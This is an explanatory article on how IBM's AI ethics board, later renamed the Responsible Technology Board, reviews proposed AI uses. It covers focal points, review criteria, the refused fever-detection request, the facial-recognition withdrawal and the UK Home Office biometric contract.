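# How IBM's AI Ethics Board reviews proposed uses of AI

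## Who reviews proposed uses of AI at IBM?

IBM's Responsible Technology Board, formerly the AI Ethics Board, is an internal committee of executives and researchers, separate from the company's board of directors. It reviews AI products, client projects and internal uses of AI that may raise ethical problems, and it can require changes to them. Employees called focal points screen proposals inside each business unit and send the harder ones to the committee. Most of the public information about this arrangement comes from IBM, its executives, or people who have worked with the company.

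### Why IBM reviews its clients' uses of AI

IBM sells mainly to other organisations. Its *Proxy Statement* (2026), which it sends to stockholders before their annual meeting, reports that IBM took in $67.5 billion in 2025 and that software and consulting made up more than 75 percent of its business. The statement describes IBM's own AI models as smaller models for business clients, who may build hundreds of systems on a single one. *How IBM is preparing for a new era of A.I. ethics* (Baram, 2021) lists Citibank, Lufthansa, Sonoma County in California and the UN Environment Programme among IBM's clients and partners.

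IBM reviews "use cases", meaning a particular use of a technology by particular people for a particular purpose, because looking at a product alone reveals little about possible harm. Much depends on what the client does with it. Two board members discussed an example in *How a human-centered approach is building trustworthy AI* (2021), an IBM-funded episode of the podcast Smart Talks with IBM. Software that spots people without face masks would probably be acceptable if it identified nobody, but matching those faces against a database without consent would be unacceptable. Matching a face to a known employee was a harder case, which the board would want to discuss.

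IBM also often builds the client's system. John Thomas, a board member, led IBM teams that design such systems. In IBM's *Balancing innovation and trust*, he said the board's primary role in client work was to make sure that what IBM implements meets IBM's own principles.

### From discussion group to decision-making body

The board grew out of a group of researchers. Francesca Rossi, a computer scientist, joined IBM in 2015 with a mandate to work on AI ethics and convened 40 colleagues to explore the subject. Green and Lim (2021) recount this history in *3 lessons from IBM on designing responsible, ethical AI*. Their employers, the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University and the World Economic Forum, had just published a joint case study of IBM. Rossi's group wrote a paper, *Learning to trust AI systems*, in which IBM committed to setting up an internal AI ethics board.

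The commitment gave the board an advisory role at first and left authority to govern for later. The board would "discuss, advise and guide (eventually govern)" the development and deployment of AI by IBM and its clients, according to the wording that Ganapini (2021) quotes in *Responsible Use of Technology*. Ganapini, a philosopher at the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, disclosed that she was then working with a research team under Rossi.

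In 2018 IBM published its Principles for Trust and Transparency. Their current wording requires technology to augment human capabilities, to rest on responsible data governance, and to be open and transparent. IBM added five "pillars" for AI systems: explainability, fairness, robustness, transparency and privacy. It still listed all five in March 2026, but by July its website listed four, with explanations now part of transparency.

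The ethics board received its mandate in 2019, by IBM's account. *IBM's CPO 'on the cutting edge' of technology in privacy* (Bryant) reports that Christina Montgomery, a lawyer who had been secretary to IBM's board of directors, became chief privacy officer that year. She also became the ethics board's co-chair alongside Rossi. Montgomery later told the *Smart Talks* podcast that an AI ethics board already existed when she took the job. She said researchers and others who understood the technology deeply had good discussions there, but the board had no authority to make decisions and many parts of the business were not represented. Her task was to give it that authority, bring in the missing departments and make centralised decisions possible.

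Her account may explain a discrepancy over dates. Reuters reported in 2021 that IBM's committee dated from 2018, and Jesus Mantas, a senior IBM consultant on the board, also traced its guidance to work with the World Economic Forum that year. In its five-year review of the board, IBM (2024) says the board was formed in 2019. If a discussion group existed in 2018 and gained the power to decide in 2019, both dates are right. This is an inference, however, based on one executive's description, in a programme IBM sponsored, of a body she had been asked to improve.

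By January 2021, IBM had promised to share its governance structure with organisations that joined the Global AI Action Alliance. Its media brief in the World Economic Forum's *Media Fact Sheet and FAQ Global AI Action Alliance* (2021) described a board that guided technology decisions across the company.

### The Policy Advisory Committee and the board

The Policy Advisory Committee, a group of senior global leaders, oversees the board and helps set the company's strategy and tolerance for risk, IBM explained in late 2023. IBM did not name the committee's members then or in its 2024 review. The board therefore works within risk limits that top management helped set.

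The board itself is the central body for reviewing ethical questions and deciding them. IBM's 2023 description gives it a wide field: policies, practices, communications, research, products and services. Reuters put its size in 2021 at about 20 department leaders. Montgomery told the podcast that lawyers, developers, researchers and human-resources staff all took part, and she considered this breadth unusual among technology companies. IBM has published the names of some members besides the co-chairs:

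| Member | Post at IBM when named as a member |
|---|---|
| Seth Dobrin | Global Chief AI Officer |
| Kitty Chaney Reed | Chief Leadership, Culture and Inclusion Officer |
| Justina Nixon-Saintil | Chief Impact Officer |
| Roslyn Docktor | Technology and science policy |
| Kush Varshney | IBM Fellow, in the research division |
| Ritika Gunnar | General manager, product management for data and AI software |
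| Christina Shim | Chief Sustainability Officer |
| John Thomas | Vice president, solution architecture |
| Jesus Mantas | Global Managing Partner |
| Jon Lester | Vice president, human-resources technology, data and AI |

Dobrin was listed as a member in 2021, and the others were listed around the board's fifth anniversary. All ten worked for IBM, and several ran operations that could produce cases for review. Lester had presented to the board several times on AI for human resources before he joined it. Gunnar managed the software products that IBM was selling. These members know the technology and the commercial setting well, but they also have an interest in seeing projects go ahead. IBM does not explain in its 2023 or 2024 descriptions whether members step aside when a proposal comes from their own unit.

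Besides reviewing individual cases, the board publishes papers on the risks of AI, supports staff training and takes positions on regulation. Through a programme called Ethics by Design, it also issues guidance for teams to follow from the first concept of a system onwards. Green and Lim report that IBM required every business unit to adopt this method. Montgomery presented it as the board's main answer to biased AI, intended to change ordinary practice throughout the company, including in projects the board would never see.

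A small staff supports these groups. In 2023 IBM called it the CPO AI Ethics Project Office, after the chief privacy officer. The office passes information between the groups, helps set the board's agendas and briefs board members on industry trends and company strategy. It also analyses use cases, according to the CV of Elizabeth (Betsy) Greytok, the IBM lawyer who led its formation between 2020 and 2023.

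### Focal points, leads and volunteers

A committee of about 20 people could not watch over all of IBM, which had more than 345,000 employees in over 175 countries when Green and Lim wrote. They gave this scale as the reason the board relied on focal points.

A focal point represents a business unit and is its first contact on AI ethics. The job includes looking for ethical concerns in the unit's projects, reducing the risks of each use case and passing cases to the board where necessary. Focal points can also start a review themselves, according to IBM's Security Intelligence site, which summarized a case study by the research firm Gartner. In its 2024 review, IBM named the focal points and the board as the two groups most responsible for reviewing the ethical risks of proposed uses.

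Green and Lim make clear that focal points hold official roles. IBM's 2023 description adds that they are trained in AI ethics but doesn't specify how long the training lasts or what it covers. All IBM employees learn some AI ethics in their required annual education and can earn a further badge, so "trained" could mean anything from a short course to serious preparation. That description, the 2024 review, and Green and Lim's article all omit how many focal points there are, how IBM chooses them, and whom they report to.

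The most important of these gaps is whom the focal points report to. A focal point helps decide which of a unit's projects the board will see. One whose pay and promotion depend on the unit's head may find it awkward to refer a profitable project to the board, while one who reports to the privacy office would be freer to do so. Without knowing which arrangement IBM uses, an outsider cannot tell how independent the first screening is.

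Each business unit also has Privacy and AI Leads. IBM listed them among the board's supporting groups in 2024 but did not describe their duties. They were not among the four core roles IBM set out in 2023. Their title suggests a link with the Integrated Governance Program, the company-wide compliance system that IBM built by extending its privacy programme to data and AI. If so, they probably deal more with legal and regulatory requirements, while focal points handle ethical questions, though one person could conceivably do both jobs.

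The Advocacy Network consists of volunteers who promote IBM's technology ethics principles within their own teams and join the board's projects. Some come from IBM's Business Resource Groups, which employees form around a shared interest or background, and IBM credits these groups with helping to inform the board's positions. Montgomery described joining as informal, with people taking part because they cared about the subject, were already working on it or wanted to publish. Advocates can raise a concern or shape a policy paper, but IBM does not describe them as having the power to approve or stop a use case.

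### New leadership and a new name

Montgomery left IBM in 2025, and General Motors hired her as its chief privacy and trust officer, according to Bloomberg Law's *GM Hires IBM's Top AI Governance Lawyer as Ex-Law Head Exits* (May 13, 2025). An IBM spokesman confirmed her departure and declined to say whether the company planned to replace her.

By July 2026 IBM's website named Greytok and Rossi as co-chairs, so the board still paired a company lawyer with an AI researcher. Greytok's CV lists the co-chairmanship under the post she took up in April 2025, associate general counsel for responsible technology, but does not give the month she became co-chair. The same post put her in charge of IBM's programme for reviewing technology ethics and regulatory compliance. In the two years before that, she was the lawyer supporting the development and sale of IBM's foundation models, the large models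 that clients adapt to their own purposes.

It is unclear exactly when IBM renamed the board. The company still used "AI Ethics Board" in November 2024 and had switched to "Responsible Technology Board" by February 2026. Greytok's CV uses the old name for the job she began in April 2025, which hints that the change came after that, though people don't always update their CVs carefully.

The new name fits the board's remit, which already extended beyond AI. In 2024 IBM asked the board to govern AI "and other technologies", and the July 2026 page mentions quantum computing as an example. That page also describes the board's mission as providing governance, standards and the practical application of principles, whereas the 2024 text referred to governance and decision-making. The change does not necessarily mean the board lost authority, since IBM used "governance and decision-making" again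 in a short description of the renamed board in August 2026.

It is harder to tell what has happened below the board. The November 2024 review describes the focal points as a working part of the system, but IBM does not mention them, the Advocacy Network or the Policy Advisory Committee on its July 2026 page. IBM says there that it puts the principles into practice through the Integrated Governance Program, training and software tools. The page is a short overview that also advertises IBM's services, so the omission is weak evidence that any of these groups has gone. IBM may have kept the focal points, renamed them or moved their work into the compliance programme.

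## How does a proposal move from a business unit to the board?

IBM calls its review of use cases the Tech Ethics Use Case Assessment. Jonathan Reed's *What should an AI ethics governance framework look like?* (2024), an article for an IBM website, gives the most detailed public account of the steps. Reed, a freelance technology writer, was summarising the case study Gartner published in September 2023, so his description is second-hand and may be out of date in places. IBM outlined the same route more briefly in its 2024 review.

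### From a concern to a referral

When someone identifies an ethical issue in a use case, the business unit's focal point opens an assessment. If the risk is low, the focal point handles the case within the unit, and the project doesn't have to wait for the board. If the risk is higher, someone completes a formal risk assessment and the case goes to the board.

Reed doesn't explain who writes the formal assessment or how high the risk must be to require one. IBM is no more exact, writing in 2023 that focal points escalate issues "where required" and in 2024 that they forward projects "as necessary". Both phrases leave room for judgement, and the focal point is the first to decide whether to escalate.

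IBM keeps a list of uses that require the board's approval, and the focal point must refer any proposal for one of them to the board. Reed gives no examples from the list, so outsiders can't tell whether it covers a few narrow uses or whole fields such as policing.

Volunteer advocates may also take part in reviews. Montgomery (2023), in *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM*, told a US Senate subcommittee that the board works with focal points and advocates to review use cases, but she did not describe what the advocates contribute.

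### What reviewers check

Reed lists four criteria for judging a use case. He introduces them as examples, so there may be others.

| Criterion | What reviewers consider |
|---|---|
| Properties and intended use | What the system is for, who will use it, how risky it is, and whether it could cause harm or violate anyone's rights |
| Regulatory compliance | Whether the project will handle data safely and follow privacy law and industry rules |
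| Previously reviewed use cases | What the board concluded about earlier cases and what happened next, and whether the use is on the list that requires board approval |
| Alignment with IBM's principles | Whether the system is fair, transparent, explainable, robust and protective of privacy |

In its 2024 review, IBM lists some more specific points that the assessment covers: the type of data behind the technology, who will use it and where, and whether it could have unintended secondary uses that cause harm. The last point requires reviewers to consider uses the client hasn't asked for. A shop that bought a system to count shoppers, for instance, could later use it to follow a particular employee around the store.

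Location matters partly because laws and attitudes differ. Montgomery said in SecurityWeek's *Ethical AI, Possibility or Pipe Dream?* that a technology acceptable in one country may be unacceptable in another, and that obeying local law was only the baseline.

The legal check seems to come before the board's discussion. Montgomery said on Smart Talks with IBM in 2021 that she couldn't think of a case the board had turned down for fear of regulators, because a project with a legal problem would not have reached it. By her account, the board spends its time on projects that are lawful but questionable. This may have changed as governments passed AI-specific laws. By late 2023, IBM described the board's reviews as a check against both the company's principles and the "evolving regulatory landscape".

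IBM also has a catalogue, the Risk Atlas, to help reviewers find risks they might overlook. It lists more than 60 risks from generative AI, foundation models and machine learning. The atlas is based on a white paper by the board, and Montgomery said in Futurum Group's *The Six Five Insider with Christina Montgomery* (2024) that the board had essentially started the work. IBM has built the atlas into watsonx.governance, the software it sells for overseeing AI. In the software, a user fills in a questionnaire about a use case and gets a profile of the risks that apply to it, to help choose guardrails.

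Designing such a questionnaire is difficult. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (2025) describes an attempt that started with five risks from the atlas. A panel of AI risk researchers linked each risk to one or more stages in developing a model, and the paper concludes from this exercise that projects need questionnaires at different stages. The questionnaires were meant for product owners, subject specialists and general users, so they include background information to help people answer. *AI Risk Atlas* (2025) presents a related set of tools, in which a language model picks out the risks most relevant to a use case. An organisation can also add its own risks and questions.

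Both methods depend on what the person filling in the form knows and discloses. If a project owner leaves out a likely use, the profile will probably miss the risks that go with it. IBM's focal points may well use the questionnaire themselves, since IBM runs its compliance programme on watsonx.governance. This is uncertain, though, because in the 2024 review IBM presents the questionnaire as a product feature and not as a step in its own process.

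### Does every use case get an assessment?

Kitty Chaney Reed, a member of the board, wrote in the 2024 review that the board and the focal points together ensure that "every AI use case" is meticulously assessed for ethical implications. In Jonathan Reed's account, the focal point starts an assessment only if there is an ethical issue. Assessing every use case can uncover problems nobody had noticed, whereas under Jonathan Reed's account somebody has to notice an issue before the assessment starts.

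IBM's other descriptions mostly suggest that the board sees only some cases. Around the board's fifth anniversary, IBM wrote that the board assesses individual cases that "could potentially raise ethical issues", and an older IBM page uses nearly the same wording. But Chaney Reed was speaking of the board and the focal points together. Her statement could fit IBM's descriptions of the board if the focal points look at everything and forward only a few cases, but it would still conflict with Jonathan Reed's account of how an assessment starts.

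IBM's compliance records offer another way to reconcile the two accounts. According to IBM's *Building trust in AI* (March 2024), a company-wide system registers each new instance of AI that IBM puts into production and assesses it for potential risks. If Chaney Reed meant this assessment, every such system gets some kind of risk check, and those that raise an ethical issue get a fuller review. This seems the most likely explanation, but it leaves doubt about systems that IBM builds and a client then runs, because IBM describes the records as covering models that IBM manages. Jonathan Reed's version is the better guide to how an ethics review begins, because he was setting out a procedure, while Chaney Reed's sentence is a short tribute in an anniversary publication.

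Ethics by Design, the guidance that teams follow while building a system, should catch some of what the reviews miss. IBM issued it as an internal playbook in 2021, and Montgomery compared it to the way companies had earlier built privacy and security into their ordinary work. For AI that IBM uses itself, she said, the guidance continues to apply during use, but for products and client systems it applies only until deployment. It therefore doesn't cover a client's later use of the system for a new purpose, so the reviewers have good reason to consider secondary uses beforehand.

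### How earlier decisions guide later ones

Because previous cases are one of the four criteria, a focal point can look up how the board judged a similar proposal and what it advised the team to do next. In December 2023, IBM stated that it makes the results of the board's reviews available to all employees, including focal points. A project team could therefore check how the board judged a similar idea before spending months on a proposal.

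Board member Seth Dobrin said on Smart Talks with IBM that the board's rules for pandemic technology set out what teams could do without asking and which kinds of project they had to bring in for discussion. He thought that good governance should speed up work and that teams needed to hear what they could do as well as what they couldn't.

Relying on precedent is risky, however, because two projects can use the same software but differ in an important respect, such as the country or the people whose data it processes. A focal point who sees only that the board approved "a chatbot for customer service" might approve a similar chatbot that advises people in debt without enough scrutiny. To avoid such mistakes, employees would need the board's reasons and conditions as well as its decision. IBM's statement refers only to "results", which could mean the decision alone or all three.

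### What the board asks and what it can decide

Teams can present proposals to the board in person. Jon Lester, who had done so for human resources, said the board's knowledge had helped his team.

Members have described some of the questions they ask. Montgomery told SecurityWeek that IBM starts by asking whether it should do something, not just whether it can. Christina Shim, another member, told Technology Magazine (2025) that the board considers whether IBM would want to stand behind the project, whether it is transparent, whether the approach is biased, and whether the ownership of the data is in order. She said that little in this area is clear-cut.

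Dobrin added a test that many companies use. Once Montgomery and the other lawyers had said that a project raised no legal issue, the board would discuss what would happen if a story about it appeared on the front page of the New York Times or the Wall Street Journal. The test is quick and makes members consider how a project looks to people outside IBM, but embarrassment to IBM is only a rough guide to harm. A system that treats a few hundred people in a small town unfairly may never make the news. Montgomery replied that the concern went beyond headlines to whether clients and society would keep trusting IBM, which is a broader standard but still tied to the company's interests.

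The board has several options short of a plain yes or no. Montgomery listed the main ones for SecurityWeek:

- IBM can refuse to sell a technology at all.
- It can restrict which customers may buy it.
- It can put conditions in the contract.
- It can build technical restrictions into the product to prevent misuse.

The board can also approve a project as it stands or require the team to change it. Dobrin said on the podcast that during the pandemic the board sometimes accepted a risk in a doubtful case, on condition that IBM went back later to fix any problems. Montgomery said the board had refined some transactions and stopped others.

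Shim said the board puts forward "recommendations", which sounds weaker than the decision-making power IBM and Montgomery have described. She may have used the word loosely, or the board may advise in some cases and decide in others.

It is also unclear what happens when members disagree, or when a business unit objects to their decision. A host of the Futurum Group interview asked Montgomery whether there was a vote, or a way to raise a red flag and pause a product. She answered "absolutely", then talked about testing IBM's technology internally without describing a voting rule. The Policy Advisory Committee oversees the board, so it would be the obvious place to take a dispute, but neither IBM's 2023 description nor its 2024 review mentions a case going there. Those two documents contain no deadlines, voting rules or appeals procedure, and neither does IBM's *Trustworthy AI at scale* (2025),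 which sets out the company's safety and governance framework after it signed international commitments in Seoul.

### How IBM records and tracks cases

The Integrated Governance Program handles ethics cases alongside privacy matters, AI systems and requests to clear data for use. It keeps its records in the Privacy and AI Management System, which by March 2024 was tracking more than 5,500 applications and business processes across IBM. Once a model is live, the system monitors its fairness and quality and checks for drift, a change in the model's behaviour or accuracy over time. When IBM's practice falls short of a rule, the system assigns tasks to the people responsible. Staff can check the document trail to confirm that the problem was fixed.

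The same trail could show whether a team had met the board's conditions. IBM does not say that the board's guardrails become tasks in the system, although it lists "tech ethics use cases" among the matters the programme handles. IBM's *Accelerating innovation through centralized AI governance*, published in 2025, says that the board's work and the management system previously ran in parallel, and that IBM created the programme to bring them together.

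That account also partly clarifies what the Privacy and AI Leads in each business unit do, since it states that "business unit AI leads" run the programme. IBM has also placed compliance specialists in the units to help manage assessments and controls for new AI systems, according to an IBM case study in the *AI Governance in Practice Report 2025* (2025). A project team may therefore deal with a focal point about ethics and with other colleagues about compliance.

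Brown's *Four strategic shifts to supercharge value creation with your AI governance program* (2025) gives IBM's own account of how it built the programme. The board designed it with the privacy office, the chief data office and the company's regulatory lawyers. Its software flags possible compliance problems early, and developers can choose from a catalogue of models and datasets that IBM has already cleared for potential reuse. Brown expected IBM to add an AI "risk advisor" later in 2025. Lee Cox, the executive in charge of the programme, told her he wanted the advisor to recommend a course of action and then carry out whatever the user decided.

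Clearing a model in advance saves time, but a particular use of it may still need an ethics review. IBM estimates that over eight months from early 2024, the time needed to process requests for clearance to use data fell by 58 percent for third-party data and 62 percent for its own. These figures don't measure how long an ethics review takes.

### A hypothetical case: ranking job applicants

Suppose a retailer in New York City asks IBM to build a tool that ranks job applicants. We don't know how IBM would rule on this request.

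Somebody at IBM would first have to recognise an ethical issue, which should not be difficult here. In her Senate testimony, Montgomery contrasted a chatbot that recommends restaurants with systems that support decisions on credit, housing or employment, and argued for stricter rules where the risk is greatest. A focal point who agreed with her would struggle to call the project low-risk.

The focal point would then examine the data. If the tool learned from the retailer's past hiring, it could repeat old preferences. The *Smart Talks* episode described a company whose earlier applicants had been mostly men, and whose hiring algorithm screened out women almost regardless of their suitability. Location would matter too, because New York City has a law on automated employment decision tools, which IBM cites as an example of the local rules companies must follow. The retailer might also later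 put the tool to a secondary use, such as deciding which existing staff to lay off.

The focal point would next search for earlier cases and check the list of uses that require board approval. The search might turn up Lester's work on IBM's own workforce, where the principle was that humans would continue to make decisions about humans. Applying that principle to the retailer would take some thought, because if 1,000 people apply and recruiters read only the 20 highest-ranked applications, a human makes the final choice but the software has in effect rejected 980 people.

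If the focal point judged the risk higher, or the use was on the list, the case would go to the board with a formal risk assessment. Montgomery urged Congress to require companies to assess high-risk systems for bias and other effects on the public, so the assessment would probably include bias tests. Members might ask whether applicants would know that software had ranked them, whether the retailer had the right to use the old applications, and how the project would look on a newspaper's front page.

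The board could approve the tool, refuse it or attach guardrails. For example, it might require the software to show recruiters the reasons for each ranking, or require a contract term forbidding its use on current employees. IBM would then have a record of the case in its governance system. But if the retailer ran the tool on its own computers, IBM might be unable to see whether recruiters ever read past the first 20 names.

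## Which projects has the board changed or stopped?

IBM has described one refused client project in some detail and briefly mentioned a few other cases. Most date from the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments and companies wanted technology to trace contacts, monitor temperatures and support social distancing.

### The fever-detection request

Early in the pandemic, the board rejected a client's request to customise facial-recognition technology to spot fevers and face coverings. Montgomery, then its co-chair, explained the decision in a 2021 Reuters report, which Euronews published as *Voice mimicry and mind control*. She said the board had concluded that manual checks would be enough and would intrude less on people's privacy, because nobody would keep the photos for an AI database.

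On this account, the board compared the client's plan with a simpler way of doing the same job and preferred the simpler way. It did not reject facial recognition as such, and might have decided differently in another setting. One guard with a thermometer can check everybody who enters a small office, but a large airport would need dozens of guards, so the case for cameras would look stronger there. The Reuters report doesn't mention where the client wanted to use the system.

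It doesn't name the client or the country either, or give the exact date, the value of the deal or the result of any vote. We also don't know what the client did next. It may have accepted the board's reasoning and checked people by hand, or bought a similar system from another supplier. If it bought another system, the refusal would have kept IBM out of the project, but people would still have been subject to the cameras.

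Reuters reported that Microsoft weighed the benefits of voice-mimicking software for people with impaired speech against the danger of deepfakes. *Ethics panels reject and delay biometrics, AI projects for Google, IBM, Microsoft*, a summary of that report in the trade publication Biometric Update, mistakenly attributes this review to IBM, so the case doesn't belong in the IBM board's record.

### Detecting a mask and identifying a person

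IBM's podcast advertisement from November 2021 gives a better idea of which uses board members would accept. The transcript of Smart Talks with IBM doesn't label the speakers, but the person who gave the example of face masks appears to be Seth Dobrin. The speaker accepted software that detects a missing mask without identifying the person, but objected to identifying strangers without their consent. In the harder case of a known employee, the board would want to discuss whether the software should supply a name or only alert a security guard to go over. The speaker said IBM had faced this question during the pandemic.

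IBM had already drawn similar distinctions in public. *"Precision Regulation" and Facial Recognition*, an undated post by Montgomery and a colleague, set out three categories. The post evidently predates IBM's exit from the facial-recognition business.

| Category | What the software does | Uses IBM mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Face detection | Finds a face in an image without identifying the person | Counting people to reduce congestion, estimating the size of a crowd |
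| Facial authentication | Compares a face with one stored profile ("one-to-one") | Unlocking a phone, boarding a plane |
| Facial matching | Compares a face with many others in a database ("one-to-many") | Finding missing children, locating suspects |

Identifying an employee by face falls somewhere between face detection, such as spotting a missing mask, and facial matching, such as searching a database of strangers. Picking one worker out of a staff directory is technically a one-to-many search, but the directory is limited and the employer has a relationship with everyone in it. That relationship alone doesn't make the use acceptable, because workers may find it hard to refuse when their employer asks for consent.

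The example is hard to reconcile with the refusal of the fever-detection request, which also involved detecting face coverings. If anonymous detection was acceptable, the client had probably asked for something more, such as a system that stored images or recognised individuals. Montgomery's remark about keeping photos suggests this. Alternatively, the board's views may have changed between early 2020 and late 2021, or the speaker may have been giving his own opinion, since "I think we'd be okay with that" does not sound like a formal ruling.

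### Pandemic guardrails and the Digital Health Pass

By July 2020 IBM had written guardrails for COVID-19 technology. According to its report of a public discussion that month, they required privacy and security to be built into a system's design and tightly restricted what data the system could collect and how anyone could use it. The board applied the guardrails when it evaluated new projects. Dobrin said teams could also learn from them which kinds of work could proceed without going to the board.

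A count of rejected cases would understate the board's influence, because a team that reads the guardrails and drops its plan for a contact-tracing app never submits a proposal. But a team could decide too readily that its project was within the guardrails, and the board might never hear of it.

Montgomery said on the podcast that the Digital Health Pass "came through the board multiple times" while IBM was considering immunity certificates and vaccine passports. She added that the product didn't necessarily turn out to be a vaccine passport, which suggests that the idea changed along the way. She didn't explain what the board had asked for, or whether the changes came from the board, the product team or the market. The repeated reviews show at least that the board could return to a project as it developed.

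A speaker who seems to be Montgomery pointed out that no US law prevented IBM from using facial recognition at its own workplaces. She said the company had made "principled decisions" that went beyond its legal duties, which implies that it chose not to use the technology there, although she did not say so.

She said that over about two years the board had refined some transactions and stopped others because "they were not the right thing to do". She didn't say how many it had refined or stopped, or how many cases it had seen, so we can't calculate how often it intervened. "Refined" could mean anything from adding a sentence to a contract to completely redesigning a project.

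### Who decided to leave facial recognition?

IBM's best-known decision about AI ethics came from its chief executive. On June 8, 2020, two weeks after a police officer killed George Floyd in Minneapolis, Arvind Krishna wrote to members of the US Congress about racial justice and police reform. He announced that IBM no longer offered "general purpose" facial recognition or analysis software. *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance* (Meyer, 2020) quotes the letter's promise to oppose any use of the technology, including other vendors' products, for mass surveillance, racial profiling or violations of basic human rights.

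Several earlier events led up to the decision. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, a test of commercial systems that analysed faces. Meyer reports that IBM's system had an error rate of 0.3 percent for lighter-skinned men and as much as 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women. IBM tried to address this in January 2019 by releasing a more varied collection of a million faces. Two months later NBC revealed that the company had taken the photos from Flickr without asking the photographers or the people in them. *The influential project that sparked the end of IBM's facial recognition program* (Rivero, 2020) recounts this history and adds that IBM quietly removed its "Detect Faces" tool from its public programming interface in September 2019.

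An IBM representative told Axios, in *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020), that the company had made the decisions over months and had already informed its customers. Krishna had been chief executive only since April, so the discussions may have begun under his predecessor. *IBM's decision to abandon facial recognition technology fueled by years of debate* (2020), published by The Nation Thailand, cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that Krishna's move followed more than two years of criticism from human rights and privacy advocates.

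None of these four reports mentions the ethics board. IBM's own review of the board's first five years praises its influence at length but doesn't mention the withdrawal. If the board had made the decision, IBM would have had good reason to credit it there. But the review doesn't describe any particular refusal, so the omission is only modest evidence against the board having made it. The board may well have advised Krishna, especially as Montgomery had written publicly about facial recognition. The safest description is that the chief executive announced a company decision and that the board's part in it is unknown.

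Reuters reported that IBM announced the withdrawal six months after the board refused the fever-detection request. But the announcement came in June 2020, and December 2019 was too early for a client to want fever checks because of the pandemic. The interval was probably a few months at most, or Reuters may have been counting to a later statement. *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*, by the journalist Mark Wilding, quotes one from September 2020, which would fit a refusal in March.

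The refusal shows that the board could say no, but it is a weak test of whether the board would do so when a lot of money was at stake. By early 2020 IBM had withdrawn its public face-detection tool and was probably already winding down the rest of its facial recognition work. Facial recognition was also a very small part of IBM's business, according to an analyst quoted in The Nation Thailand. Turning down custom work in this area would have been easier than refusing a contract in a growing part of the business.

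### How much did IBM give up?

Krishna's letter did not define "general purpose", and reports from 2020 differ on how much IBM withdrew. IBM told Axios that it would stop marketing, selling and updating the products but would support existing clients as needed. Rivero, who had received an email from the company, described a broader withdrawal, in which IBM was no longer researching, developing or selling facial recognition tools to any client and was not using the technology itself. The Nation Thailand's source said IBM would keep some kinds of recognition, including face scans to authenticate a device.

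These differences became important in 2023, when IBM won a contract from the Home Office, the British ministry responsible for policing and immigration. The ministry received two bids and concluded the deal with IBM on June 28, according to its award notice (Home Office, 2023). IBM would supply and run a platform for matching biometric data for an initial five years, with options for three more. The notice valued the contract at £65.7 million, but the figure later fell to £54.7 million, according to Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and 'general purpose' fear*.

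The work has five stages. The first two concern fingerprint searches for the police. The third brings face matching for immigration onto the platform, and the fourth moves passport and other records there. The fifth is "facial matching for law enforcement".

Wilding, who investigated the contract for Liberty Investigates and The Verge, pointed out that the platform would compare a person's photo with many images in a database. IBM had said in September 2020 that this kind of facial recognition, known as one-to-many, carried the greatest risk of mass surveillance, racial profiling and other human rights abuses. Matt Mahmoudi, a researcher at Amnesty International, told Wilding that no use of one-to-many facial recognition was compatible with human rights law and that IBM should stop selling it. Kojo Kyerewaa of Black Lives Matter UK accused the company of stepping over "the body and memory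 of George Floyd" to win the contract.

IBM denied breaking its word. Its spokesman Imtiaz Mufti told Wilding that the company still did not offer general-purpose facial recognition or support its use for mass surveillance. The platform, he said, helped police and immigration officers identify suspects from fingerprints and photos. It couldn't take in video, which a system would normally need to pick faces out of a crowd. An IBM spokesperson also told the trade publication ERP Today that the work was consistent with the 2020 commitment, according to WRAL TechWire's *Amnesty International exec questions IBM's $70M facial recognition deal with UK* (2023).

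IBM's defence is reasonably consistent with the letter. Krishna had given up "general purpose" software, and a system for one ministry is arguably more specific. The company's earlier post had also defended facial matching as a way to find suspects, provided the police published reports on its use and people checked the results. Mufti's point about video is also a real distinction, because searching for one suspect's photo is different from scanning everybody in a street.

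The contract is much harder to reconcile with the broader withdrawal that Rivero reported, under which IBM would not sell facial recognition to any client. IBM could argue that it was only running a platform for another company's algorithm. The Home Office notice lists "matching engine software" as part of the system and doesn't name its maker. But Mufti did not make that argument in the reply that Wilding quotes. Biometric Update observed that if IBM defined "general purpose" now, it would risk appearing to change its criteria after the fact.

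IBM had already taken a similar contract after the letter. In August 2020 the Home Office hired it, for £7 million, to work on a national police data service. Biometric Update's *Home Office signs £7M deal with IBM to build controversial biometric database* describes IBM's part as supplying an interface for officers to search police databases, using the existing Police National Database's biometric algorithm. According to TechSpot, IBM took down the web post containing Krishna's letter, apparently in early 2022. This made the original wording harder to find, but IBM was still citing the commitment in 2023.

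The important question is whether the ethics board reviewed the 2023 contract. Under the procedure Reed described, a face-matching system for the police would be an obvious candidate for referral, and it could well be on the list of uses that require the board's approval. In the replies Wilding quotes, IBM defends the project without mentioning a review. The board might have approved it with guardrails, possibly including the lack of video, but that is speculation. If IBM had said briefly that the board examined the contract, and given the board's reasons, outsiders would have learned more about how IBM applies its principles than they can from the fever-detection case.

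### Brain implants, generative AI and agents

The board has also discussed some technologies before any client project using them became public. In 2021 IBM told Reuters that the board had begun to consider how to police neurotechnology, implants and wearable devices that connect brains to computers. Montgomery said the devices could help people with impairments control their movements, but hackers might one day manipulate thoughts. About two years later, on another episode of Smart Talks with IBM, she still listed neurotechnology and quantum computers among the emerging issues. IBM does not seem to have announced a rule or a decision about a particular device.

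The public record on generative AI also gives little detail about what the board changed. In the 2023 episode, Montgomery said that her team and the board had worked closely with the developers of watsonx.governance. The board helped to shape that product, but she gave no example of a feature it had added or removed. IBM's review of the board's first five years mentions papers on foundation models and on keeping people in charge of decisions, as well as a detailed look at IBM's Consulting Assistants, AI tools meant to supplement what people can do. This comes closer to a real project than most of the board's publications, but IBM presents it as an illustration of good practice. Jon Lester's several presentations on AI for human resources do not show what the board changed either, because he praised its advice without saying what it was.

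The board then turned to AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks with some independence and call on other software. In March 2025 it published a paper on their opportunities and risks, IBM's *AI agents* (2025). IBM's *Agentic AI* (2025), a set of slides, names the board as the author. The paper links several risks to the range of autonomy agents may have. As an example of what agents can do well, it describes a project in which IBM Consulting combined a series of agents for a life sciences company, to produce technical documents faster while keeping the facts traceable. The paper doesn't state whether a focal point or the board had assessed the project first.

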